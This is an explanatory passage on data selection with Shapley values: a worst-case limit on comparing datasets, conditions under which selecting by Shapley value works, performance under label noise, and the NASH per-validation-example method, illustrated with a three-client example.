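Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the first case, every pair of clients is equally good. In the second, clients 1 and 3 are a better pair than clients 1 and 2, but nobody could tell this from the values.

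Wang and colleagues prove a general limit on rules that use only Shapley values to decide which of two datasets is better. If every utility function is possible, such a rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first dataset is better and its worst-case chance when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves (1/2 + 1/2). This is because the Shapley value reduces $2^n - 1$ coalition values to $n$ numbers, so many different games have the same Shapley values. The limit also holds for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, so changing the coalition-size weights would not solve the problem.

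Real utilities are more regular than this worst case. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing the $k$ highest Shapley values is optimal for every $k$ if the utility has the form

$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

with an increasing function $f$. A contributor with a larger $w_i$ then adds at least as much as another to every coalition that contains neither, so the Shapley values follow the order of the weights.

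Weighted voting games have this form, so the large contributor's high credit is a good reason to choose it first when building a small coalition, even though the full coalition doesn't need it.

Selecting data by Shapley value also works when some of the data is bad. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, the clean examples have the highest values. Wang and colleagues found support for this in experiments with logistic regression. On clean datasets, selection by Shapley value was about as good as an average random selection and clearly worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random selection. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that the values can rank good data.

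They predict whether the method will work by fitting a function of the form above to the coalition values already collected for estimating the Shapley values. Selection was good when the function fit closely, but results varied widely when it fit poorly, so a poor fit was less informative. They are less confident about comparisons between datasets from different fields.

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) accept the diagnosis but not the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that a single value based on overall test accuracy hides which test questions a training example helps with, so two examples with equal values may help with the same questions or with different ones. Their method, NASH, calculates Shapley values separately for each validation example. It then applies a function with diminishing returns to each total, so that further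 help with a validation example that is already well covered counts for less.

In the second case with the three clients, clients 1 and 2 each have credits of 1/6, 1/6 and 0 for A, B and C, while client 3 has 0, 0 and 1/3. Clients 1 and 2 together have 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and clients 1 and 3 together have 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Each pair's credits add up to 2/3, as in ordinary data Shapley. But the square roots add up to 1.15 for clients 1 and 2 and 1.39 for clients 1 and 3, so the method chooses the better pair. In the first case, all pairs correctly tie.

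The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example either never hurts or never helps the prediction for a given validation example, whatever other data is present. Tian and colleagues report that violations are rare and that the method selects data substantially better than ordinary Shapley values, with little extra computation. But NASH chooses examples as a group, so an example's usefulness depends on which others have already been chosen and no longer corresponds to a fixed share of credit.
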